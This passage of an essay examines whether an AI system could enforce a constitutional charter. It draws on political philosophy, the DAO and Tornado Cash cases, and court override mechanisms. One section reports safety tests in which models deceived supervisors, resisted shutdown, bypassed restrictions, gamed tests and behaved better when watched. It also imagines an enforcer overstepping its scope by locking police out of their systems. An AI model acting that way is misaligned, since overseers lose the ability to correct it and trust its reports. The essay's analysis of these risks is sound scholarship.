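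Rama's remark about reprisals has a similar weakness, because a technician with Diella's password could feel threatened even though Diella could not. Prosecutors allege that the group held a businessman captive and threatened him to make him drop a challenge to a tender.

The chatbot has had a more modest success. According to Jakes, it lets people apply online for documents and appointments that used to require bribes. A clerk can invent a delay and charge for removing it, but nobody has that opportunity when a portal issues the same certificate to everyone who qualifies. The argument from disinterest works well here because the rules for issuing a birth certificate leave almost nothing to decide, and an applicant who is refused one can easily tell that something is wrong. Choosing the best bidder for a motorway takes more judgment, as does deciding whether 500 metres is reasonable.

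### Disinterested but not independent

Judicial independence usually means that judges can rule against the government without suffering for it. A machine can't suffer for a ruling, but it may still depend on the government it rules against to pay for its electricity, servers and maintenance.

Winter expects the greatest long-term danger to come from the legislature. He thinks that even if a future system judged at least as well as humans in every respect, the courts would lose democratic legitimacy once humans were removed. Legislatures could then justify writing ever more specific laws that left the machine little discretion, which would move power from the courts to the legislature. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for the wording of the law or for having chosen a biased machine, and even parties that valued judicial independence might give in to pressure to restrict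 the machine further.

Another scholar, Michaels, fears a similar shift for a different reason. He argues that a legal system without human judges would lose its community of lawyers and professors, and that few people would then notice abuses of power. Winter is less worried and thinks public attention might move from sensational cases to lawmaking, which could be an improvement. He presents his own account as a risk and says it is highly uncertain where the shift would lead.

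Critics of judicial discretion have asked for some of what Winter fears. A charter that names a distance for assemblies also leaves the enforcer less to decide. The danger comes when the legislature sets the limits on its own power this precisely. The 58 members who passed the security act could not amend the charter by an ordinary vote, but they might pass a law instructing the machine's operators to treat any distance under 600 metres as reasonable.

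A human court might refuse to follow such a law. Its judges might act from principle, but they might also act from pride in their office or fear of looking like the government's servants. In this case, those personal interests would protect the charter. A machine's operators would probably install the instruction as an update, and the machine would have no pride to make it refuse. Removing an enforcer's interests therefore removes some of its reasons to resist the government as well as its reasons to cheat.

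### Goals that nobody gave it

A machine's own statements can't settle whether it has interests of its own. Diella's script disclaimed personal interests, but the avatar also told parliament that it felt hurt by critics who called its role unconstitutional, as Jakes reports. Neither statement is evidence of anything inside the system, because an LLM can produce either one on request.

Behaviour is better evidence. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers ran many exercises to see what models do when their task conflicts with their instructions. In a typical exercise, a model works in a simulated company with access to email or a computer system, and discovers that managers intend to replace it. In some runs, models deceived their supervisors, interfered with a shutdown mechanism or bypassed restrictions that blocked their goal. Models have also scored highly on tests without doing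 the work the tests were supposed to measure. Some behaved better when they appeared to recognise that they were being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

The problem also led OpenAI to shelve the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company found the fault before releasing the model. But authorised scope is what lawyers would call jurisdiction, and a court that ignores its jurisdiction is dangerous even when it means well. An enforcer with this fault might receive a case about the 96-hour section, void the section, and then lock the police out of their custody system to make sure they complied.

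Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows that a model has interests. Sceptics point out that testers design the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, often leave the model few other options, and sometimes tell it that its goal matters above everything else. LLMs are also trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model may simply be continuing a familiar plot. Its behaviour can change when testers reword the prompt slightly, whereas a person who wanted to keep her job would still want it if her manager rephrased an email.

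Those who take the results more seriously reply that a model could try to avoid shutdown without any wish to survive. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has more access, so a model trained to finish tasks may learn to avoid shutdown in order to finish them. On this account, the behaviour should become more of a concern as models get better at planning, whether or not they are conscious.

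For judging an enforcer, much of this dispute can be left open. The tests are weak evidence that anything can go well or badly for a model, which is what an interest means in the ordinary sense. But the precautions that constitutions take against judges' interests are really precautions against their effects. If a machine reliably favoured its own continued operation, litigants would be in the same position as if it had a career to protect. (Whether having goals would also make it a ruler depends on what an agent is.)

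Examiners could test for this much as they tested for favouritism between farmers and students. They could write two budget acts that are identical except that one cuts funding for a court registry and the other cuts funding for the enforcer's servers. If the machine found a breach of the charter only in the second, it would be acting as if it had a stake. They could do the same with two acts that each regulate a different software company, one of which built the machine. A model that recognised the test might still hide the preference, so it would be safer to send any case about the enforcer or its maker to somebody else. The same rule applies to human judges whose own salaries or relatives are in dispute, and it takes little effort to follow.

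### A judge with nothing at stake

Some critics argue the opposite, that an enforcer should have something at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend role-reversibility, an ideal of democratic equality under which people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and this makes judgment a form of self-rule. A machine can't be a defendant, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

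They chose this argument because they expect the usual case for keeping humans involved, that humans catch disastrous mistakes machines miss, to become less convincing as machines improve. Role-reversibility does not depend on accuracy, so it would still be a reason to keep human judges even if machines made better decisions by every measure.

Human judges only partly meet the ideal. A judge who upholds the 96-hour section could in principle spend 96 hours in a cell, but she is much less likely to than a teenager in a poor district. Legislators may also have formal protection. Jakes mentions an Albanian deputy prime minister whose parliamentary immunity stood in the way of a corruption case against her.

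Putting oneself in another person's place can also distort judgment. In the strip-search experiment, judges were more willing to protect all inmates when the student protester sued than when the violent suspect did, although the policy was the same. The experiment did not test why, but the judges may have found it easier to imagine themselves or their children as the student. If so, putting themselves in another's place, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value, led them to protect inmates less when the suspect sued.

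In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. This is a more serious objection to robot sentencing than to a machine enforcer of rights. A judge can show mercy to a thief by giving her a shorter sentence than she deserves. But if the police ask to hold a suspect for 60 hours when the charter allows 48, an enforcer that showed the police mercy would take away the suspect's right.

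Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. The form may be necessary to achieve those ends when humans judge, but there may be other ways to achieve them when AI systems do. He concludes more generally that new technologies can separate a form from its purpose by changing the circumstances, so people should examine each on its own.

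If one purpose is to stop people from imposing burdens they would never bear themselves, the detention clause may already serve it. The people who adopted the 48-hour limit could all be arrested, and the machine adds nothing to their choice. But under the assembly clause, somebody still has to choose a distance. If it comes from the model's training, the people who influenced it may be engineers in another country who will never march on this parliament.

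A panel of citizens drawn by lot could set the distance and leave the machine to apply it. Everyone on the panel would then live under the rule they had made. This would satisfy anyone who cares about role-reversibility for its effects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could still object that the machine deciding a particular marcher's case could never be in her position.

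## Deciding whether it is an instrument or an agent

Like the machine, a speed bump can never be in a driver's position, but we wouldn't call it a ruler. It slows a joyrider and a midwife equally, and drivers who object to it can complain to the council. A police officer who decides which cars may pass is different, because drivers depend on what she wants.

The counter-majoritarian objection assumes the enforcer is like the officer, an unelected body that decides by its own judgment. If so, critics can reasonably ask who put it above a parliament. But if it is more like the speed bump, it makes little sense to ask why nobody elected it, and critics should take their complaint to whoever installed it.

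### What makes something an agent

Philip Pettit, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), gives an account of agency that he considers standard. An agent can reliably bring about some result in varying conditions, guided by how it represents its surroundings. Read generously, this covers a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees by tracking the temperature. To tell a thermostat from a judge, it helps to look separately for four features, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

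- Goals: it works towards some result.
- Beliefs: it keeps track of how things are, and may be mistaken.
- Options: it could do more than one thing, and something in it selects which.
- Adjustment: when an obstacle blocks one course, it tries another.

The four features do not include consciousness. A local council has all four through its members' meetings and votes, and Pettit counts councils and states as agents. The table applies the criteria to three possible enforcers.

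| | Fixed program | LLM answering one question | System that plans and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | None beyond the comparison in its code | To answer as its training rewarded, until the answer ends | To protect the charter, for as long as it runs |
| Beliefs | The number that a clerk types in | A detailed picture of the case, from the file and its training | The same, plus what it learns as events unfold |
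| Options | None | Many possible rulings | Many rulings and many other actions |
| Adjustment | None | Within one answer | Tries another route when one fails |

Suppose the legislature passes the 96-hour section again but calls holding people behind a locked door an "invitation to remain". A clerk finds no mention of detention in the bill and types a zero, so the fixed program lets the bill through. An LLM would probably classify this as detention. But if the police ignored its ruling, it would have no information about that unless somebody supplied it.

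The planning system could be the same LLM with a memory, access to police records and an instruction to protect the charter. It could detect that officers were still holding people on the third day, write to their commander, and write to his superior if he did not reply. So engineers can turn a question-answering model into an agent by adding software around it, without retraining it. Rights enforcement gives them a reason to do so, because a government that loses over a 500-metre rule can try 490 metres, and it could easily get around a machine that never checked what happened next.

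Pettit also distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. A council that wants to keep the public safe works out what to do as each danger arises. The lifeguards it hires follow ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer getting cramp in deep water. Pettit thinks the lifeguards could still dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An enforcer that only followed plans could therefore be a master, as long as it was an agent with unchecked power. On his account, it would also have to know it had that power, so a thermostat would not qualify even if it could freeze somebody to death.

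### Depending on things and depending on people

In *Emile, or Education* (1762), Rousseau argues that dependence on things comes from nature and does no harm to freedom, while dependence on other people corrupts masters and slaves alike. For example, a child who cannot reach an apple learns something about height, but a child whose nurse withholds it learns to wheedle. Rousseau concludes that if no human force could bend a nation's laws, just as none can bend the laws of nature, depending on other people would become like depending on things. A machine that no minister can intimidate seems to offer laws of this kind.

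In his *Lettre à Monsieur le Marquis de Mirabeau* of 26 July 1767, Rousseau wrote that the great problem in politics was to find a form of government that puts law above man. He compared it to squaring the circle and finding longitude at sea, and admitted he thought it had no solution. Mirabeau belonged to a school of economists who recommended "legal despotism", in which self-evident natural laws would bind an absolute ruler. Rousseau replied that the two words contradicted each other. If law could not stand above man, he would rather put a man as far above the law as possible.

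Rousseau compared his political problem to squaring the circle and finding longitude at sea. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, but by 1767 John Harrison's sea watch had already kept time well enough on trial voyages for sailors to find their longitude. Defenders of machine enforcement think the right machine can solve Rousseau's problem too.

Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett give the contrast between things and people a modern form by arguing that only an agent can dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Lovett as saying that "to be dominated is to have a master". A storm can ruin a farmer without dominating him, because it does not choose its path.

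*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) applies this to government. They argue that automated systems have no wills or intentions and so cannot dominate. Every decision that moves from an official to a machine therefore leaves citizens less dependent on someone else's will. One example is a police officer's power to search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if voters approved the standard and can challenge its use, the authorities will often defer to the officer. People in the street therefore still depend on his choice, and may have to flatter him or worry about his mood, as they would not with a machine.

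Pettit would deny that such discretion is always domination. According to Sparks and Jayaram, he thinks it is unproblematic if people can contest the decision, they share equal influence over the law behind it, they have good reason to trust the official, and the law rests on reasons that all can accept. An unwelcome decision is then just "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply that these conditions are hard to meet, and that anyone the police have searched will still feel at an officer's mercy. But if Pettit is right, a human judge who meets his conditions dominates nobody, and replacing her with a machine does not make anyone freer in his sense.

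The argument also depends on what kind of machine replaces her. Sparks and Jayaram assume a system that applies rules without discretion. A program for the 48-hour limit fits that description well enough. In a footnote, they make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from their concerns. Such AI is more relevant to a proposal to let an AI system decide which laws are unreasonable and then check that officials obey.

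Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He thinks people object to masters and caste systems because these place somebody above them. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he holds that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to each other. On this view, a marcher can be inferior to a minister but not to a computer.

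Sparks and Jayaram use Kolodny's earlier work to support automation. He wrote favourably of inherited laws, because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. He also pointed out that people have equal influence over a lottery's result because they have none. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that nobody could influence would put nobody above anybody else. But an earthquake also puts nobody above anybody else. The argument shows that people are equally powerless, which is an odd justification to give citizens when the enforcer has just overridden a vote they won by 58 to 42.

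Pettit thinks Kolodny has misidentified the complaint. He uses the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. If Nora's problem is having somebody above her, it is enough for Torvald to be kind and perhaps regret his power. But if the problem is domination, only a change in the law will help, because she still needs his permission to live as she likes, however kind he is. Pettit seems right about Nora, who has good reason to want more than kindness from a husband who might change his mind.

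How much the question of agency matters depends on this dispute. If the enforcer is an agent, Pettit's theory implies that it could be a master even if it ruled kindly. On Kolodny's theory, the machine still would not be the marcher's superior, though he grants that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable. Any superiors she had would be among the people who made the machine or run it.

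### The people who arrange the things

Rousseau's *Emile* gave critics an example of how the people who train and configure a machine enforcer can hide their power. They are in much the same position as the tutor in the book. His pupil thinks that only things, not people, constrain him, but the tutor has arranged many of those things in advance. Rousseau observes that no subjection is so complete as one that looks like freedom, and he advises the tutor to let the boy believe he is in charge while the tutor really is.

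Sparks and Jayaram give two replies to this objection. One is that even if the machine transmits its makers' will, the makers had to decide in general and in advance, which is better than an official deciding when he sees who is in front of him. They cite Lovett, who argues that a powerful group gives up some of its power when it writes its privileges down and keeps to them. Members of the weaker groups at least know what to expect and no longer need to curry favour.

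That is a good reply for the 48-hour limit. For the assembly clause, it assumes that the makers decided on a distance, but they may have chosen only a training method and a page of instructions. They did not know how the machine would rule, so they could not have told the organisers of a march what to expect.

The other reply is that the people's representatives could install the system, let citizens contest its decisions, and restrict it to reasons that everyone can accept. It would then transmit only the public's will. This could work for a tax office, but not for a charter enforcer, whose job is to restrain those representatives.

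Not everyone who might influence the machine has power over the people it rules. Pettit distinguishes between an agent who can interfere with you now and the possibility that such an agent will appear. A vendor that can send an update tonight already has power over the marchers, even if it never sends one, but a stranger who might one day steal the vendor's password does not have that power yet. The marchers may still worry about how likely the theft is.

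Some philosophers think this search for a person or group is a mistake, because a system can dominate people by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses warehouses where an algorithm has replaced the human boss. The algorithm assigns the work and can cut the hours of people who fall behind its targets, or dismiss them, and they typically cannot contest this. For the workers, this is much like having a master. Pettit and Lovett usually answer that systems help some agents dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone. On that view, the workers' master is the company that installed the algorithm and could switch it off.

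Kolodny agrees that it is hard to make sense of domination without identifying "some person, group, or thing that dominates". In the warehouse, this is fairly easy, because the company wanted the targets met. It is harder when a machine reaches a decision that nobody wanted or foresaw. Since Pettit requires a dominating agent to know its own power, engineers who accidentally shaped how the machine interprets assembly may not dominate anyone through it. If they don't, and the machine is not an agent, nobody dominates the marcher, although she still cannot march where she wants.

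### Rule by nobody

Critics can accept that the machine has no will and still call its rule tyrannical. In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody. She warned that it was still a form of rule, and might turn out to be one of the cruellest and most tyrannical. She explained in *On Violence* (1970) that a tyrant is traditionally understood as a ruler who does not have to answer for what he does, and that under rule by nobody there is no one left who could even be asked to answer.

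A law might keep demonstrators 50 metres from a hospital entrance, and the machine enforcer might void it as an unreasonable limit on assembly. A patient then has to walk through a shouting crowd to her appointment. The minister tells her that he supported the law and did not make the decision to void it, and the engineers say they never considered hospitals. They may all be telling the truth, so the patient has lost a protection and cannot find anyone who decided to remove it.

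Sparks and Jayaram argue for automation, but they describe something similar. People can complain about a clerk who was only following rules, but they cannot sensibly blame him. They can blame the designer of the system, but the further the designer is from the decision, the more easily he can say he did not foresee it. A human official, by contrast, can feel the force of somebody's resentment. Sparks and Jayaram think this mutual vulnerability may be an important part of a democratic community. They are not sure, because society is not like a marriage and citizens can also criticise a decision in other ways.

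Arendt's argument needs some limit, because nobody answers for a flood either, and a flood is not a tyrant. The enforcer differs from a flood because people built it and gave its rulings legal effect, and they could have done otherwise. That also suggests a reply to Arendt. Pettit observes that an injustice may have no offender and still leave someone to complain to, such as a state that can put it right. A worker whose skills a new technology has made useless can demand help from the state without accusing it of anything. In the same way, the patient can demand that the state restore the hospital law, even if nobody meant to take it away. That demand helps her much less if the state cannot correct the machine.

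Whether the machine has a mind matters less than whether anybody has accepted responsibility for it. A speed bump has no mind, but the reason people don't call it tyrannical is that the council that installed it can remove it.

### The dilemma

A machine simple enough to be a mere instrument cannot enforce the whole charter, because it cannot apply a word like "unreasonably". A machine that can apply the word has to make the kind of choice that rulers make, such as whether to allow a ban at 200 metres or one at 500.

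To apply the clause's standard, a system has to respond to whatever makes a ban on an assembly reasonable, including facts that its makers never listed, such as a hospital inside the 500 metres. That requires something like beliefs, and more than one possible answer. A very simple program could rule on assemblies without meeting these requirements, but it would not disprove the first claim. If it used a table of permitted distances, the author of the table would already have interpreted the clause, and the program would only be applying a rule. If it tossed a coin, it would produce a ruling in every case without any agency, but it would not be applying the clause, because the result would not depend on whether the ban was reasonable.

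Judgment may not require goals, however, which offers a way out of the dilemma. An LLM that answers one question can weigh a ban tolerably well and then stop. Defenders of a machine that enforces rights can argue that judgment without further goals is not rule. When a landlord and a tenant cannot agree on a fair rent, they sometimes ask a surveyor to set one. She uses a great deal of judgment, but nobody would call her a ruler, because she has no plans for the street and will probably forget the flat once she has sent her report.

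This argument is better than the claim that machines only follow rules, because it admits that the enforcer makes choices. An enforcer with no further goals would also lack much of what republicans fear in a master. It could not trade a ruling for a favour, and it would not punish the legislature for past criticism. Lawyers would still flatter it mildly by learning which phrasings tended to win and using them, but the machine would gain nothing from this.

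But the landlord and the tenant both agreed to the surveyor and can discard her report if they both dislike it, whereas the legislature cannot discard an enforcer's ruling that voids its act. Separate rulings also add up to a policy. If the machine gives great weight to news coverage in every case, marchers throughout the country will end up far from the people they want to confront. A government that adopted this policy would have to defend it, but the machine would have produced it one case at a time, even though the policy was never its goal.

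The argument also fails to answer the counter-majoritarian objection. Bickel objected to judges' judgment prevailing over that of elected representatives, not to judges' ambition, and his objection would apply equally to a machine that had no goals. A judge who upholds or voids the ban on the day before she retires has no further goals in office, but her ruling has the same authority as any she made before. So an enforcer without further goals may not be a master in Pettit's sense, but under the assembly clause it would still override elected representatives, which is what Bickel objected to.

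Even the limited defence depends on the system remaining as its designers described it. If they later let it monitor the police, they give it a continuing goal and ways to pursue it. They also cannot assume that it has no other ways, because models in safety tests have sometimes worked around restrictions that blocked their tasks.

The dilemma arises only if the machine is given the word "unreasonably" and left to work out the rest. The choice is then between a tool that cannot do the job adequately and one that does the work of a ruler. A simple program can usually apply a number, so the dilemma does not arise for the 48-hour limit or for a distance that somebody else has already fixed.

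### Two attempts at code without a ruler

People have already tried to run institutions with software that is supposedly outside anyone's control. The DAO was an investment fund that opened in 2016 on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs called smart contracts. It had no conventional managers. Investors would vote on projects, and a smart contract would hold the money and pay it out. According to the fund's website, the code prevailed over any description of the fund that conflicted with it. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million at the time.

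In June 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the code. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before updating the investor's balance. The attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the update, so the contract kept paying out against the same balance. It lost about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft, because the code allowed it and the code was the contract. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter.

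The letter had a point about the fund's terms. People who called the withdrawal a theft had to appeal to what investors had expected or what the programmers had intended, and the terms gave neither any authority. The fund's rules kept the money in a separate account for several weeks, which left time to argue. Ethereum's developers proposed new software that would rewrite the record and return the ether. People voted on the proposal online, with votes weighted by how much ether they held. About 87% of the ether voted was in favour, but holders of only around a twentieth of all ether took part. In July, most of the people who ran the network installed the new software. Those who thought it betrayed the whole idea of Ethereum kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

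So some people had been able to overrule the code, although nobody had appointed them. Whether they were already rulers before the theft depends on how well organised they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lovett's idea of a latent team as a group of people who have solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. The thousands of strangers running the same software were not obviously such a team in May, but they had become one by July, when they had developers to propose a change and a way to vote on it. The investors were glad of this, but anyone who had trusted that the record could never change had been wrong about who controlled it.

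The other case involved code that really was beyond anyone's control. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on the smart contracts that nobody could alter. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up the power to change these contracts.

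The statute allowed the government to block "property" in which foreigners had an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owners can keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone, including the North Koreans, out of these contracts, so they were not property and the statute did not cover them. The court acknowledged that this left a gap in the law but held that only Congress could fill it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

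These contracts are about as close as software has come to Rousseau's laws that no human force can bend. They only accept a deposit, check a mathematical proof that the person withdrawing is entitled to the money, and pay. None of these steps requires a judgment about what is reasonable. Although nobody controls the contracts, a Dutch court convicted one of their developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. It held the makers responsible for what the software did because it worked as they had designed it.

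A state could build its charter enforcer the same way, so that no minister, vendor or technician could ever change it. This would protect it against secret updates, but it would also make the enforcer's mistakes permanent, including its ruling on the hospital. To reverse that ruling, people would have to do what Ethereum's users did and persuade enough of those who carry out the machine's decisions to stop.

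## Finding who can question, overrule or replace it

A patient who wants the hospital law back shouldn't have to wait until enough officials refuse to obey the machine that voided it. Most constitutions give people more orderly ways to correct a bad decision. The table compares a typical constitutional court with the machine enforcer in the example on five questions about these ways, assuming the machine's designers made no special arrangements.

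| | Human constitutional court | Machine enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain the decision? | The judges who made it, usually in a published opinion | Nobody. The machine may produce reasons, but no person has to defend them |
| To whom? | The parties who argued the case, and the public | Whoever reads the output |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The court itself in a later case, and in some countries the legislature | Nobody, unless the law provides an override |
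| Who can change the norm? | Those with power to amend the charter | The same people, but an update can change how the machine reads the norm without an amendment |
| Who can replace the decider? | Usually elected politicians, when a judge dies, retires or finishes a term | Whoever controls the contract and the retraining |

A country could fill every gap in the right-hand column by law, for example by requiring a named official to defend each ruling in public or by letting a human court hear appeals. But each addition would bring back some of the human will that the machine's defenders wanted to remove.

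### How voters reach a court

Voters have more influence over judges than the counter-majoritarian objection suggests. The political scientist Robert Dahl found in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that a new justice joined the US Supreme Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term. Presidents rarely choose justices who oppose their policies, and the Senate must approve their choices. Dahl concluded that the views dominant on the Court are never out of line for long with those of the politicians who win elections.

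Dahl tested this on the 78 cases in which the Court had struck down federal legislation. In 38 of them, it had ruled within four years of the law's passage, when the majority behind the law was probably still in power. Of those 38 cases, 23 involved major policies, and in 17 of the 23 Congress and the president eventually got what they wanted anyway. In most of the other six, the majority had collapsed or dropped the policy. Dahl had no opinion polls for most of this period, so he used a majority in Congress together with the president as a stand-in for a majority of citizens.

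The Court could still cause long delays. Congress outlawed child labour in 1916, but the Court struck down the law by five votes to four in 1918 and blocked a second attempt in 1922. Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states approved it. Congress passed another law in 1938, and the Court, by then made up mostly of President Franklin Roosevelt's appointees, upheld it in 1941.

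Vacancies on the Court now come less often than Dahl's average. In *Term Limits for the Supreme Court* (2006), Calabresi and Lindgren object that justices stay longer and to a greater age than ever before, and note that no seat became vacant between 1994 and the middle of 2005. According to the Brennan Center's *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (2024), the average US term from 1993 to 2023 was 28.2 years. If every justice served that long, a court of nine would have a vacancy about every three years.

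Justices can also choose when to leave. The New Republic's *How an Alito Retirement Could Allow Trump to Reshape the Supreme Court* (2026) says that conservative justices who wanted a conservative successor had a reason to retire before the November elections. Samuel Alito, who is 76, seemed the most likely to retire, but in August he confirmed that he would stay another term, according to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) reports that the Democrats could keep any vacancy open if they win the Senate.

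For reasons like these, *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) calls Dahl's view of the Court "no longer defensible". That may be true of the United States, but the problem is the length of the terms, which a country can shorten. Germany's constitutional judges serve 12 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Modify Supreme Court Justices’ Tenure* describes similar proposals for term or age limits in the US, made partly because vacancies now arise irregularly.

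Defenders of machine enforcement can also use Dahl's findings, because a court that stays close to the governing majority is bad at protecting people the majority dislikes. By 1957 the Court had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which covers speech and assembly. Dahl also counted about 15 cases in which it had used the constitution to protect a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one, such as slaveholders over slaves. If voters kept electing majorities that wanted marchers 500 metres away, a court of the kind Dahl describes would probably come to accept the ban, while a machine that never changed would keep rejecting it.

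### Retraining as appointment

A machine never retires, so a country could elect ten successive legislatures without changing what interprets its charter. By contrast, at Dahl's average rate of appointment, a court would receive nine new members in about sixteen and a half years.

Retraining the machine would give later generations some influence again, but it would be like replacing all nine Supreme Court justices at once. A president usually fills one seat at a time, in public, with a named person whom senators can question. At one justice every 22 months, appointing a majority takes more than nine years, which is longer than two full presidential terms. If the government controls the retraining, the machine no longer limits the government. If the vendor controls it, a company in effect appoints the country's highest court, and any loyalty it hid in the new version could go unnoticed for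 years.

A state could imitate human appointments by running nine different models and replacing one every 22 months, after a vote in the legislature. Legislators could test a candidate model on a thousand old cases before voting, whereas human nominees usually decline to say how they would rule. This seems to improve accountability, but it would also let the 58 members pick the version that upholds their ban. Justices have often disappointed the presidents who appointed them, and courts are independent partly because nobody can test a human nominee this thoroughly.

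Nine models might not provide nine independent opinions, either. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects most legal AI systems to rely on a handful of base models, the large general systems that companies adapt for particular jobs. The system that drafts a country's laws and the one that judges them could then have the same values and make the same mistakes. Kolt also warns that an AI system with influence over the rules for AI could loosen them for itself. Models already play a small part in writing such rules. Anthropic, an AI company, credits several of its Claude models with helping to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

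### Three ways to overrule a ruling

If nobody can replace the enforcer, it matters more whether anyone can overrule its decisions. Countries have tried different rules on this for human courts, and the outcome for the security act would be different under each.

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982) lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights. These include peaceful assembly and freedom from arbitrary detention, but not the right to vote. The declaration expires after five years, but the legislature can renew it. Five years is also normally the longest a Canadian legislature can sit, so voters get an election before each renewal. Quebec used the section in 2019 for a law that bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work, and renewed the declaration in 2024.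 In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a legislature must say which rights it is overriding but need not justify doing so.

With an override like this, the legislature could pass the security act again by the same 58 votes to 42, and both sections would take effect for five years. This answers the critics well on the assembly ban, because elected members would replace the machine's reading of "unreasonably" with their own, and voters could punish them for it. On detention, the members would have no rival reading to offer and would be breaking a promise everyone understands. A charter could exclude the detention clause from the override, as Canada's excludes the right to vote.

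The United Kingdom gives its judges less power. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court can declare an act of parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the act stays in force until parliament or a minister changes it. In December 2004, the country's highest court made such a declaration about the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Most of the detainees stayed locked up until parliament replaced the detention power in March 2005. Parliament doesn't always act so quickly. A Scottish court declared the ban on voting by prisoners incompatible in 2007, and the ban was still in the statute a decade later.

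If the machine could only make declarations, the police could go on holding suspects for 96 hours, and marchers would have to stay 500 metres away while ministers considered the matter. Its rulings would have no effect until humans acted, so it would be an adviser rather than an enforcer, although politicians would find its advice embarrassing to ignore. That may be enough for the assembly ban, where reasonable people disagree about the answer, but it is not enough for a suspect in his third day in a cell.

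The remaining route is to amend the charter. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Amendments can overturn a court's ruling, but slowly. The Supreme Court blocked a federal income tax in 1895, and the amendment that permitted one came into force in 1913. If the country in the example requires two-thirds of its 100 legislators, the 58 who voted for the security act are nine short, and any 34 members can keep the machine's reading of "unreasonably" in place indefinitely by refusing to vote for an amendment.

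The same would be true under a human court, but there a majority that fails to amend the charter can still wait for the judges to retire or change their minds. American reformers won on child labour that way after their amendment failed. If the machine were frozen and no one could override it, a majority could get its way only by amending the charter.

### A decider who can answer for its reasons

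An override may satisfy the legislature, but a marcher who has lost her case may also want someone to explain the ruling to her. Tasioulas begins with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. Slave doctors rush between slave patients, prescribe by trial and error, and explain nothing. A doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes only with consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine trained on a large amount of data.

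He holds that the thin rule of law mainly protects rational autonomy. By this he means people's capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. Clear, public and stable rules respect this capacity because people can take the law into account before they act. He argues that officials should also respect it in how they reach their decisions.

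One requirement is an explanation that the loser can understand and that gives the legal reasons that actually produced the ruling. A machine like the enforcer that had only learned the ministry's drafting style would not meet this requirement.

Tasioulas thinks a machine that could explain its decisions perfectly would still not be answerable for them. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to matching her decisions to it, and to each particular decision as the one it requires. She can therefore take responsibility for the ruling, which even a litigant who thinks it badly wrong may value. On his view, a machine cannot answer for anything because it can't step back and decide whether to commit itself to the law. He adds that law creates a kind of reciprocity when citizens and officials guide themselves by the same rules and treat each other as people who can reason. This reciprocity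 is visible in a hearing, where each side argues and the judge has to respond.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, gives hearings even more weight in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). He points out that lists like Fuller's omit the chance to present evidence, question witnesses and argue before an impartial tribunal, which is what many people have in mind when they demand the rule of law. Unlike a derelict house being condemned, a person has her own view of the matter, and a tribunal applying a rule to her has to listen to it. An LLM could meet part of this requirement by replying to every point in the marchers' brief, perhaps more fully than a busy judge would. But a model that changes sides whenever someone argues back, as Coan and Surden's models did, isn't listening in Waldron's sense.

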